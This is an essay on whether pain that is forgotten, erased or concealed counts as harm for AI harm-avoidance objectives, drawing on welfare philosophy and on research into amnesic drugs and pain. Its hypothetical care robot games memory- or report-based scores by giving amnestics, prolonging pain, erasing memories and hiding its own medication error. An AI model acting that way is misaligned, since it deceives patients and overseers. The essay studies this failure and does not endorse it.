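# Whether Harms Erased from Memory Count as Harms for AI Objectives

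## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system instructed to avoid harm needs a measure of harm. Many of the measures that developers can build depend on how people feel or say they feel. A system could do well on such a measure without preventing anything, by making people forget what had happened to them or keeping them from finding out. Whether that would be a failure is a question about both engineering and welfare. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether something a person forgets or never feels can be bad for that person.

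Suppose a care robot on a burns ward is instructed to keep its patient's suffering low. Each evening the patient rates the day's suffering from 0 to 10, and the robot's developers have trained it to lower that rating. Changing the dressings hurts. The robot can give an analgesic, a drug that reduces pain while the patient is feeling it, or an amnestic, a drug that prevents or disrupts the forming of memories. With the amnestic, the patient groans through the procedure but remembers none of it by evening. One day the robot makes an antibiotic error that will keep the patient in hospital for two extra days. The patient will blame the burn unless somebody explains, and the robot can say nothing. The evening rating might be 2 after the analgesic, the amnestic or the silence, but a nurse who treated the three as interchangeable would soon be dismissed.

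### What an objective measures

The robot's instruction is a harm-avoidance objective, meaning a goal, reward or rule that directs an AI to keep harm to people low, by some measure of harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses "objective function" for the specification of the goals that an AI system pursues. In machine learning, this function usually produces a number, and training changes the system so that its behaviour earns a better number. Anything else the designers intended has no influence unless it affects that number.

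Gabriel and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example from a 2016 article by Dario Amodei and others. The designers of a household robot want a clean house and reward the robot for observing no mess. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning, or by covering itself with a towel so that it sees nothing. On the burns ward, the robot learns about the dressing change through the patient, so a drug that blocks the patient's memory keeps information from the robot, as the towel does.

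Developers can't avoid this trouble by measuring welfare itself because, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, no instrument measures pleasure. Researchers rely instead on proxies, which are measurable quantities that they expect to rise and fall with the thing they care about, such as people's reports of how they feel. A proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to the unobservable thing behind it, and convenient proxies often have low validity. Income, for example, is easy to record but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life. Most of these measures also rest on correlations, and a correlation that held while researchers were collecting data can break once somebody intervenes. Evening ratings may track a patient's day fairly well as long as nobody interferes with the patient's memory, but they may stop tracking it once the robot has access to an amnestic.

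A milder version of the problem already affects language models. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which human raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and the model is then trained to give similar answers more often. This works when a rater can judge success on the spot, as with code that runs. With advice about a marriage or a career, the answer that pleases the person now is often not the one that serves them over months, and the outcomes that would show the difference come after the conversation has ended. The evidence the paper cites concerns flattery and growing dependence on chatbots, not lost memories or hidden events, but it suggests that developers readily settle for a person's approval at one moment when it is easy to collect and a better signal would take longer.

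### Welfare, and what it consists of

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* emphasizes the words "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but not good for the painting. Giving to charity may be morally good, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Welfare can be negative, as it is for someone in terrible and lasting agony, and one can assess it at a moment or across a whole life. The choice between the two starts to matter when a bad hour has no effect on the years after it.

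Experientialism is the view that only what affects a person's conscious experience can affect that person's welfare. *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021) frames the dispute as whether things that do not enter a person's experience can change how well off that person is. Experientialists say they cannot, and "extra-experientialists" say they can. Experientialists can still count an event as a harm if the victim never learns of it, provided it affects the victim's experience. For example, a theft that nobody notices affects its victim's experience all winter if it leaves them unable to pay for heating. The two camps disagree about events whose effects never reach the person's experience.

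Hedonism, the best-known form of experientialism, is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who developed its simplest version, measured an experience by its duration and intensity. Other experientialists hold that conscious experience can be valuable for reasons other than its pleasantness.

According to desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one learns of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the rough formula that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires. A desire is satisfied when the thing the person wanted happens, even if no feeling of satisfaction follows. For example, a convincing hallucination of having written a great novel would not satisfy the desire to write one. Versions of the theory count different desires, such as the ones a person has now, the ones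 about the shape of a whole life, or the ones a person would have with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory's current popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and took people's choices as evidence of what they preferred. AI developers are in much the same position, because they have plenty of data on choices and none on pleasure.

Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge, autonomy and friendship, are good for people whether or not they are felt. Pleasure can be on the list too. Defenders of the theory disagree about what else belongs on the list and why. One group, the perfectionists, hold that the items are good for us because they perfect human nature. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal that AI should promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm, treats perfectionism as a separate, fourth kind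 of theory. It declines to choose among the four because their elements support one another: virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. That reasoning is sensible where the elements change together, but it helps less with an event that damages only one of them, such as a betrayal that the victim never discovers.

### Harm as a comparison

On the comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* states the most prominent version, the counterfactual one, on which a person suffers a harm if and only if an event occurs and the person would have been better off without it. In symbols, event *e* harms a person when *w*(*e*) < *w*(not *e*), where *w*(*e*) is the person's welfare if *e* happens and *w*(not *e*) is their welfare if it doesn't. Unruh also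 distinguishes harm in one respect from harm overall. A footballer who twists an ankle while scoring an important goal that earns a bonus may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm in one respect.

The account does not supply the theory of welfare that determines *w*. Two people can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about whether an undiscovered theft harms its victim, if one is a hedonist and the other a desire theorist.

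Whether the amnestic harms the patient also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the care robot would have changed the dressings with no drug at all, the amnestic spares the patient an evening of bad memories and perhaps leaves them better off. If the robot would have given the analgesic, the same amnestic leaves the patient with an hour of avoidable pain. Omissions are harder to classify. Almost everyone would be better off if other people had done more for them, yet few would call every favour left undone a harm. Withholding an analgesic from a burns patient does seem like one, but a bare comparison with what would have happened otherwise does not distinguish it from an ordinary favour left undone.

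People mostly get by without settling such matters, but *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives a reason why machines cannot. In its example, an autonomous car avoids hitting a stationary car, and a man named Bob is injured, though much less severely than he would have been in the collision. To judge whether the car harmed Bob, an automated system needs a formal definition of harm from its designers, because it lacks the informal understanding that a human driver has.

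### Four standard cases

Felt experience and then remembered experience link an event to a person's report of it. Felt experience is what the person feels at each moment, whether or not they later remember it. Remembered experience is how they judge the episode afterwards, from memory. Four cases break this chain in different places.

In *forgotten pain*, a patient is in pain but a drug stops the memory from forming. Anterograde amnesia is the medical term for the failure to form memories of what happens after the cause of the amnesia. The burns patient on the amnestic, for example, is in pain for an hour and cannot recall it by evening.

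In *erased memory*, a person remembers a bad event, and someone or something then removes the memory. This is retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before the amnesia's cause. The person has lived with the memory for a while, perhaps years, and may have told friends about it or made decisions because of it. The original event and the removal therefore need separate judgments.

In *concealed loss*, someone betrays or robs a person who never learns of it and feels nothing. Memory plays no part, because the victim never had anything to remember. The loss may stay hidden through luck or through concealment, which means keeping a person from learning of an event without changing the event. The robot's silence about the antibiotic is also concealment, but it is not a pure concealed loss, because the patient experiences the two extra days in hospital and lacks only the explanation.

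In *unfelt violation*, a clinician examines a fully unconscious patient without consent. The patient feels nothing, sustains no injury and never finds out.

### Harming, wronging and registering

The closest example of an unfelt violation in the philosophical literature comes from Archard (2008), who imagines in *Informed Consent* that someone takes a mouth swab from a woman sleeping with her mouth open. The swab is painless and harmless, and involves no force or deception. Archard expects most people to judge that she has been wronged, though he admits that a minority will not. He attributes the wrong to trespass on her body rather than to disrespect for her autonomy, which would be the more obvious explanation. He argues that autonomy earns its protection in decisions that shape a life, such as whom to marry, and that a brief swab is too trivial to count. The act could be a battery under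 English common law, but as Archard notes, this doesn't explain why it should be one.

To describe the example, we need to distinguish harming from wronging. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, explains how the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg did so. In one sense, to harm people is to set back their interests. A flood can do that without treating anyone unjustly, and so can a firm that takes its rivals' customers by making a better product. In another sense, to harm people is to wrong them, which Feinberg held we do when we violate their rights without justification or excuse. Using "harm" only for the setback and "wrong" only for the violation is less confusing. A large harm can then involve no wrong. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* mentions the lover who falls out of love, which may change the other person's life without being an injustice. Feinberg thought that a wrong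 also sets back its victim's interests in all but very special cases. As Archard describes her, the sleeping woman looks like one of those cases.

Court decisions about surgery without consent support the same view, though they do not quite cover a purely unfelt violation. University Hospital Southampton's *The ear, the tube and the testis* describes the case of a Mrs Murray, whose obstetrician sterilised her during a difficult caesarean section because he thought another pregnancy would be very risky. The court agreed with her that he should not have made that choice without her consent. But Mrs Murray lost the ability to conceive, and she found out. An unfelt violation has neither feature, so her case cannot show how strongly the court would have objected without them.

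A settled theory of welfare would not decide who has wronged whom either. Someone could be certain that a particular life would be best for a neighbour and still believe that nobody may impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of welfare has direct moral implications by itself.

Each of the four cases therefore raises three separate questions: whether the person suffered a harm, whether anyone wronged them, and whether a given objective would register what happened. The first depends on a theory of welfare and a comparison, the second on rights and consent, and the third on which data reach the system and when.

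In the burns ward, one patient may understand the choice and agree beforehand to an amnestic, while another may get one without being asked. Both feel the same pain and give the same evening rating, but the robot has wronged only the second. If the robot admits its error with the antibiotic, the patient is upset and the rating jumps to 6, so the objective penalises the admission rather than the error.

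Choosing the right theory of welfare would not by itself fix this problem. Suppose the developers are hedonists like Bentham, who hold that a pain matters according to how long it lasts and how intense it is. An objective based only on the evening rating would miss an hour of pain that matters under their theory. An objective based on the ward's log of procedures would include an examination performed without consent on an unconscious patient, even though it did the patient no harm under the same theory.

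## What an objective can measure: events, felt experience, memory or reports

An event causes a felt experience, the burns patient forms a memory of it, and each evening the patient reports a number based on that memory. Developers can write a harm-avoidance objective that measures any of these four, and their choice determines what a system can do to lower its score.

An event-based objective counts what happens. If *n*ₖ is the number of events of kind *k*, and *c*ₖ is the weight the designers give each one, the system minimises the weighted total *E* = Σ *c*ₖ*n*ₖ. On the ward, the counted events might include falls, medication errors and examinations without consent. An amnestic cannot lower this total, because the patient's memory does not enter into it. An analgesic cannot lower it either, because a dressing change counts once however much it hurts. The designers could add "an hour of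 severe pain" to the list of events, but they would then need a way to measure pain.

### Adding up moments

A felt-experience objective adds up what the person feels from moment to moment. The mathematics comes from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*. They call the pleasure or distress of a single moment its instant utility, *u*(*t*), which is positive for a pleasant moment, negative for an unpleasant one and zero for a neutral one. The total utility of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time *T* is then

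*U* = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) d*t*

or, with one reading a minute, simply the sum of the readings. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, uses the average over a period instead, which gives the same ranking as long as the periods are equally long.

The formula follows from three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Improving any moment never makes the total worse. If two episodes improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same. The third assumption is demanding because it requires a pain scale on which the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9. The paper also derives a weaker version for scales that only rank moments, but then someone has to work out how much worse an 8 is than a 4 before adding up the moments. In both versions, the order of the moments makes no difference, and extra distress at the end can never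 improve the total.

For avoiding harm, the distress side is enough. If *x*ₜ is the person's distress at moment *t*, the system minimises *F* = Σ *x*ₜ.

*Back to Bentham?* opens with a man who has unusually profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is equally likely to use either toaster. *F* is higher on the mornings when he picks the bad toaster, but neither his memory nor his choices would reveal this. A system that learned his preferences from his choices would therefore rate the toasters as equally good.

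The authors suggest that a benevolent social planner might take total utility as an objective function. They do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. Their formula applies when someone has already decided, on other grounds, that experience is the right thing to assess. They also treat remembering as an experience. A safari in Kenya produces feelings while it lasts and again whenever the traveller shows the slides. *F* therefore includes the distress of remembering a bad hour, counted when the remembering happens, but not the person's verdict on that hour.

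Measuring *F* is harder than asking the patient a question in the evening, but it may not require the patient's cooperation. In a study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera), an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute while the patients gave no ratings. A simple summary of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later reports. A care robot that watched the patient's face during the dressing change might do about as well. An amnestic would not necessarily spoil these readings, because the patient would still grimace.

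### Judging from memory

A memory-based objective measures how bad the episode seems to the person afterwards. If memory were accurate but incomplete, the formula would be *M* = Σ *m*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is how bad moment *t* felt and *m*ₜ is 1 if the person still remembers that moment when judging the episode and 0 if not. An amnestic sets *m*ₜ to 0 for the whole procedure. But even without a drug, people do not judge an episode by adding up its moments.

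In a 1992 experiment, people judged another person's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second series contains everything in the first plus five more bad minutes, and has a higher total (19 against 15). But the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 against 8). That average accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and adding the length of the episode explained only another 3%. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

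*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would act on such judgments about their own pain. Thirty-two male students went through two trials, in varying order. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed it to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long one.

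No student trying to keep *F* low would have chosen the long trial. As the peak-end rule predicts, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed chose it, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give average readings for the 21 of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, on a scale that ran to 14. If the decline was steady, the extra 30 seconds added about 190 point-seconds of discomfort to *F* but lowered the average of peak and end from 8.5 to about 6.5.

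The sample was small, but 24 of 37 new participants also chose the long trial when they no longer had to rate their discomfort during the trials. The experimenters did not think these people were accepting a little more pain in exchange for a better memory. The students' comments didn't point to any advantage in the long trial, and the experimenters doubted that anyone would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds. Most of the students could say which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that information when choosing. One of them muttered afterwards that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

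Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same neglect of duration in a Toronto hospital. Patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every minute and rated the whole procedure later. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and final reports, and at 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tried to change the memory deliberately in a randomised trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but milder than what had come before. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group, against 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, these patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the other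 group. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48%. Chance could easily explain that gap, though it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' histories and findings.

The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves a memory, but weaker evidence that people prefer more pain, because the two groups seem to have suffered about equally. Multiplying average pain by average length gives roughly 97 point-minutes with the added ending and 99 without it. Nearly 90% of the patients had received midazolam, a sedative that disrupts memory, but the drug apparently did not blur their sense of duration. Among patients who had no anaesthetic, the correlation between the length of the procedure and the later rating was 0.01.

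A care robot with a memory-based objective can therefore improve its score without a drug, by adding five minutes of mild, pointless discomfort to the end of each dressing change. Kahneman and colleagues saw in 1993 that doctors could be tempted to do the same, and they were unsure what consent would mean. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one again.

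A report adds one more step, *R* = *M* + *b*, where *b* stands for whatever moves the person's answer away from what they remember, such as politeness or fear of the nurse. Beliefs are another source of *b*. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) cites a study in which women who had never given birth and women who had described labour as equally painful. If people can give a plausible answer without any memory, a patient given an amnestic may still report a bad morning because everyone knows that changing burns dressings hurts. The robot could lower the rating by remarking that today's dressings had come off easily.

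The timing of the question matters too. Read and Loewenstein had people put a hand in ice water and either concentrate on the sensation or distract themselves from it, then asked how much more of it they would accept for money. The distracted group would accept less than the other group immediately afterwards, but more a week later. An objective that relied on such answers could favour either technique, depending on when its designers asked the question.

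### The burns ward in units of distress

Suppose the developers could measure the patient's distress exactly, in units that can be added together. The robot has three options for the morning's dressing change. The patient accurately remembers everything except what the amnestic blocks.

| Option | Distress during the procedure | Distress afterwards | Felt total, *F* | Remembered total, *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
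| Analgesic | 20 | 15, from side effects | 35 | 35 |
| Amnestic | 80 | 5, from side effects | 85 | 5 |
| No drug | 80 | 40, from remembering | 120 | 120 |

A robot that minimises *F* gives the analgesic, which scores 35, while the other two options score 85 and 120. A robot that minimises *M* gives the amnestic, which scores 5, while the others score 35 and 120. A robot trained on the evening report also gives the amnestic if the patient answers honestly and from memory alone. *E* is the same for all three options because each involves one dressing change.

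The amnestic's score of 5 under *M* does not depend on how much the procedure hurts, so it would still be 5 if the 80 were 800. Both objectives also rank the amnestic above no drug, so a trial that compared only those two options would show no problem with the memory-based robot. The rankings differ only when the analgesic is also an option.

Developers who care about forgotten pain still have to worry about memory if they use *F*, because a robot using *F* can still choose to erase memories. Suppose that the ward had run out of both drugs, the robot had changed the dressings without them, and it is now evening. The patient has already felt 80 units of distress and will feel another 40 from remembering. A new drug can remove the memory, with side effects of 5. Leaving the memory alone gives *F* = 80 + 40, and removing it gives *F* = 80 + 5. Nothing can change the 80, so the robot compares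 40 with 5 and erases the memory.

The same holds for any felt-experience objective. At any moment *s*, *F* consists of the distress before *s* and from *s* onwards, and an action taken at *s* can affect only the second part. The robot is consistent in refusing the amnestic in the morning and erasing the memory in the evening, because in the morning the 80 was still avoidable. Counting every moment of pain in full gives a system a good reason to prevent pain, but no reason to preserve the memory of pain that is over.

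A memory can still be worth keeping if it prevents later distress, as it would for the man with the toasters. Suppose that a patient who remembers this morning will insist on an analgesic next time, whereas one who has forgotten might go through another 80 units of distress without it. If *q* is the chance that forgetting leads to one such repeat, then, ignoring the analgesic's own drawbacks, erasing the memory leads to an expected 5 + 80*q* units, compared with 40 for keeping it. Erasing is better under *F* whenever *q* is below about 0.44. Since *F* gives no reason to keep the memory except as a warning, a robot that could promise to have the analgesic ready would make keeping it unnecessary.

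A loss can be concealed without any drug or pain. Suppose the robot finds out that somebody has stolen a coin from a collection that the patient keeps in a bank and never looks at. Telling the patient would cause 30 units of distress, and saying nothing would cause none, so silence scores better under *F*, *M* and *R*. *E* counts the theft whether or not the patient hears of it, so it gives the robot no reason to hide the theft or to mention it. To give the robot a reason to mention it, the designers would have to add concealment itself to *E*'s list. Silence might not score better under *F* if the patient could recover the coin and would otherwise have needed the money. But if the loss would never affect what the patient feels unless someone revealed it, silence always scores better under *F* as long as the news is upsetting.

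### What developers train on

Few real systems have an objective that measures only one of events, felt experience, memory or reports. An early attempt to teach a language model about welfare used descriptions of events to estimate feelings. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to write about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios and rank the scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Models were then trained to give the more pleasant scenario a higher number, *U*(*s*). In one pair, learning on one's birthday that one has cancer ranks above learning it on one's wedding day. Both scenarios are about getting the news, and a measure of pleasantness has no obvious way to count a cancer that the person hasn't heard about. The researchers meant the data to test models' knowledge, not to serve as a goal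 for them to pursue, and they covered justice, duties and virtues in separate tasks.

In intensive care, researchers have used readings from the body. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes six studies in which an algorithm learned how much of the sedative propofol to give. The researchers measured the drug's effect with the bispectral index, a monitor reading that indicates how deeply sedated a patient is. This avoids relying on memory, which is unreliable, but the objective targets sedation rather than pain, and the index does not show what the patient will remember.

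Work on emotionally supportive chatbots comes closer to measuring felt experience, although the feelings belong to simulated users. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 when the simulated user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative, respectively. Training maximises the expected total reward over the conversation, with later turns discounted. This objective is roughly *F* with the sign reversed, although the method rewards a reply for doing better than alternative replies rather than for the emotion itself.

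*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a different rule. Its simulated user is a language model with a persona and a hidden intention, and it updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100. A conversation with scores of 20, 20, 20 and 90 would earn 0.9, while one with four scores of 80 would earn only 0.8, although its total is more than twice as high. The method worked well by its own measure, raising a small model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support. But its reward emphasizes endings even more than the cold-water students did, since even the worst moment has no weight of its own.

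Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post, mostly learn from behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. If *θ*ₜ is the person's state of mind at step *t*, including beliefs and emotions, the system maximises the sum of rewards, each evaluated by the preferences in *θ*ₜ at that step. This looks like a felt-experience objective and has a similar weakness, because changing the person's state of mind can be an easy way to raise later rewards. The alternative is to evaluate every step by the preferences in the person's initial state, *θ*₀. If a patient would have hated to lose a memory, that preference could then still count against removing it, even after the memory was gone. But Carroll and colleagues show that this rule can also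 lock in any unhealthy preferences the person starts with.

Clicks are also a poor measure of how people feel, as the toaster example shows. According to Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, platforms that noticed this problem moved from clicks and likes to longer-term measures, mostly retention and continued engagement. These measure whether people come back, which people do even with things that are bad for them.

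Developers train general-purpose chatbots mainly on reports. These include raters' comparisons of answers and, according to Denton and colleagues at Google, conversational ratings and other signs of immediate satisfaction. The rater may not be the person affected by the advice, and can judge only what the model has shown them. Some developers also train models against written principles, which is closer to an event-based objective because it assesses what the model did. Even then, Denton and colleagues note, training generally assesses one answer at a time. Researchers do follow users for months with diaries and repeated surveys, but this is slow, and the results rarely reach the people who train the models.

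Anderson and colleagues want at least some training to use later evidence. They propose that companies offer an opt-in mode whose objective is long-term well-being instead of approval at the end of each turn. With the user's permission, the company would follow up days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about the user's decision. The company would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them. The cheapest alternative is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A more expensive one trains a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive compares whole conversations and prefers those that end in less regret.

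The obvious objections are that such follow-ups would be noisy, intrusive and paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult. They reply that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement without checking the results, and that users could overrule the model or leave the mode.

The proposal is a clear improvement in cases of flattery, because somebody who enjoyed hearing that a bad business plan was brilliant may feel differently after three months. It helps less with forgotten pain and concealed loss, because a questionnaire sent three weeks later is still a report from memory. The burns patient who had the amnestic will not regret an hour they cannot remember, and the coin collector will be as satisfied with life as before. One of the proposal's examples of long-term outcomes could make a difference, since it lists "more accurate beliefs"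 alongside reduced regret and progress towards goals. The collector who still believes that the coin is in the bank would do badly on that item, as long as the scorer knows about the theft.

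## How amnestic drugs separate pain from memory

So far, the amnestic on the burns ward has been an idealized drug that removes all memory of the patient's pain without changing the pain itself. Two real drugs, midazolam and propofol, come close. Midazolam is the sedative that most patients in the colonoscopy trial received, and propofol is the drug that anaesthetists most often inject to start a general anaesthetic. Both can stop memories from forming at doses that leave people awake and answering questions. But midazolam may also make some procedures less unpleasant, and people who remember nothing can still retain traces of what happened. It is also hard to show that someone who has forgotten a procedure was in pain during it.

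### Where the drugs interrupt a memory

A memory of a dressing change has to pass through several stages before the patient can report it in the evening. The first is encoding, when the brain takes in the event. The patient can briefly recall the event from short-term memory, but for the memory to last, it must go through consolidation, which stabilizes the connections between the nerve cells that carry it. Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, describe consolidation as a family of processes on different timescales. In the first minutes and hours, it depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Over months and years, it comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on networks in the brain's outer layer. The last stage is retrieval, when the patient brings the memory back to mind.

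Midazolam makes nerve cells less likely to fire. As Wang, Sun and Liang (2020) explain in *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain*, it attaches to the GABA-A receptor, which responds to an inhibitory chemical messenger. This causes the receptor's channel to open more often, letting more chloride into the cell. When injected into a vein, midazolam takes effect quickly, and the effect lasts one to two hours.

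Drowsiness alone does not explain the amnesia. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes mice that lack one type of GABA-A receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedates them as much as other mice but does not impair their memory.

Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, found a similar separation in people. They gave 25 volunteers a low dose of propofol and played them words, and the volunteers pressed a button to show whether each word named something living. Most of them answered nearly every time, only about a tenth of a second more slowly than before, and without significantly more mistakes. Once the drug had worn off, they heard a mixture of old and new words and said which ones they recognised. The score for this test is

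*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of old words that a person recognises, *F* is the share of new words that the person wrongly claims to recognise, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Pure guessing scores 0. The volunteers averaged 1.00 for words they had heard before the drug, which is roughly the score of someone who recognises 69% of the old words and falsely recognises 31% of the new ones. For words they had heard on propofol they averaged 0.26, which corresponds to about 55% and 45%. They had understood these words well enough to classify them, but could barely tell them from words they had never heard.

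Lindsay and colleagues add that midazolam also causes profound amnesia at doses too low to put people to sleep, whereas fentanyl, a powerful opioid analgesic, has almost no effect on memory by itself. The care robot's choice between an analgesic and an amnestic is therefore realistic.

Researchers disagree slightly about the stage at which midazolam disrupts memory. Wang, Sun and Liang say that it impairs encoding, while Lindsay and colleagues say that it mainly affects early consolidation, just after encoding. The evidence in Wang, Sun and Liang's review fits the second view quite well, because midazolam seems to spare short-term memory and to impair memory more the longer the delay before the test. A patient who can repeat a sentence at once but not an hour later has evidently encoded it.

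Midazolam blocks new memories from forming but does not remove old ones. In a randomised trial by Bulach, Myles and Russnak (2005), patients who received midazolam remembered events before the injection as well as the control group did, and their memory was worse only for events after it. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, a review of this family of drugs, reports that midazolam weakened a fear memory in rodents when researchers injected it into the hippocampus immediately after training. Injecting it there three hours later did not weaken the memory, and neither did injecting it into the abdomen immediately after training.

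Propofol may also impair recall of things learned shortly before it is given. Moon and colleagues taught patients a list of 15 words before eye surgery. Those who received propofol about 13 minutes after learning the list later recalled 67% of it, compared with 87% for people who had no anaesthetic. Those who received it after about 105 minutes recalled 93%. The vulnerable period seems to end between 21 and 72 minutes after learning. Even the first group could still recognise the words when they heard them again. The effect may depend on the material, since *Propofol differentially modulates the consolidation of schema-related and -unrelated memory* (2025) found no such loss for unrelated words in a list with a different design.

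A care robot could therefore use midazolam to keep a patient from remembering pain, but not to erase a memory that had already formed. It would have to give the drug before it touched the dressings.

### Whether midazolam also dulls the pain

*Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear* (2021) reports a randomised crossover experiment in which 26 healthy adults did a memory task in a brain scanner while receiving painful stimulation at intervals. They did this on saline and on sedative doses of midazolam or ketamine, an anaesthetic that works differently. Their median *d*′ for recollection was 1.78 on saline, 1.55 on ketamine and 0.73 on midazolam.

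The scans also measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different brain areas rises and falls together. Compared with saline, midazolam strengthened connections to 20 areas and weakened connections to 8, while ketamine strengthened 2 and weakened 17. Midazolam, the drug that impaired memory most, therefore left the brain's response to painful stimulation at least as well coordinated, by this measure, as it was under saline. This suggests that midazolam is unlikely to impair memory simply by blocking pain from reaching the brain. But connectivity doesn't measure pain, and the stronger connections could mean that the brain was compensating for the drug.

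Wang, Sun and Liang describe an earlier scanning study with a different result. Under light midazolam sedation, the area that registers touch and pain still responded normally to a painful stimulus, while activity linked to anticipating the pain fell. Because the reduced activity was linked to anticipation, the study does not establish some researchers' conclusion that sedation preserved sensation but removed the experience of pain. Still, dread is part of what makes a dressing change bad, so a drug that reduces it relieves some suffering even if the procedure hurts just as much.

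Patients' own ratings have not settled whether midazolam reduces pain. *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* (Conway, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combined two trials in which 190 adults received intravenous midazolam or a placebo. About 9% of the midazolam group and 17% of the placebo group had discomfort or pain, but the evidence was low quality and compatible with anything from a large benefit to none. In a separate trial of 99 adults, oral midazolam lowered pain ratings by 2 points. As with the evening rating on the burns ward, a lower score after a procedure could reflect less pain or less memory of it.

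Conway and colleagues found clearer evidence about patient satisfaction. In two trials with 123 patients, those given midazolam were 21% more likely to be satisfied with their sedation, though this does not show that they felt less pain.

### Answering without remembering

Much of the evidence that people can respond to pain and then forget it comes from general anaesthesia. Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be slack, so anaesthetists add a neuromuscular blocker, which paralyses the muscles but does not cause sleep. A patient who woke up could not move or speak. The isolated forearm technique, which Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019) explain in *General Anesthesia*, leaves one hand able to move. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before injecting the blocker, to keep the drug out of that forearm, and then asks the patient to squeeze a hand. Researchers treat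 a squeeze as a sign of connected consciousness, which is experience that includes the person's surroundings, unlike a dream.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders and colleagues (2017) asked 260 anaesthetised adults to squeeze a hand just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6%) did, and five of the twelve squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. The true rate of connected consciousness may be higher, because the researchers did not count unclear responses or repeat the test later in the operation.

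In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), about half of the responders also signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly recalled the surgery. Women responded about twice as often as men. Responses were less common when the anaesthetist gave the anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in, so some of these episodes may be avoidable.

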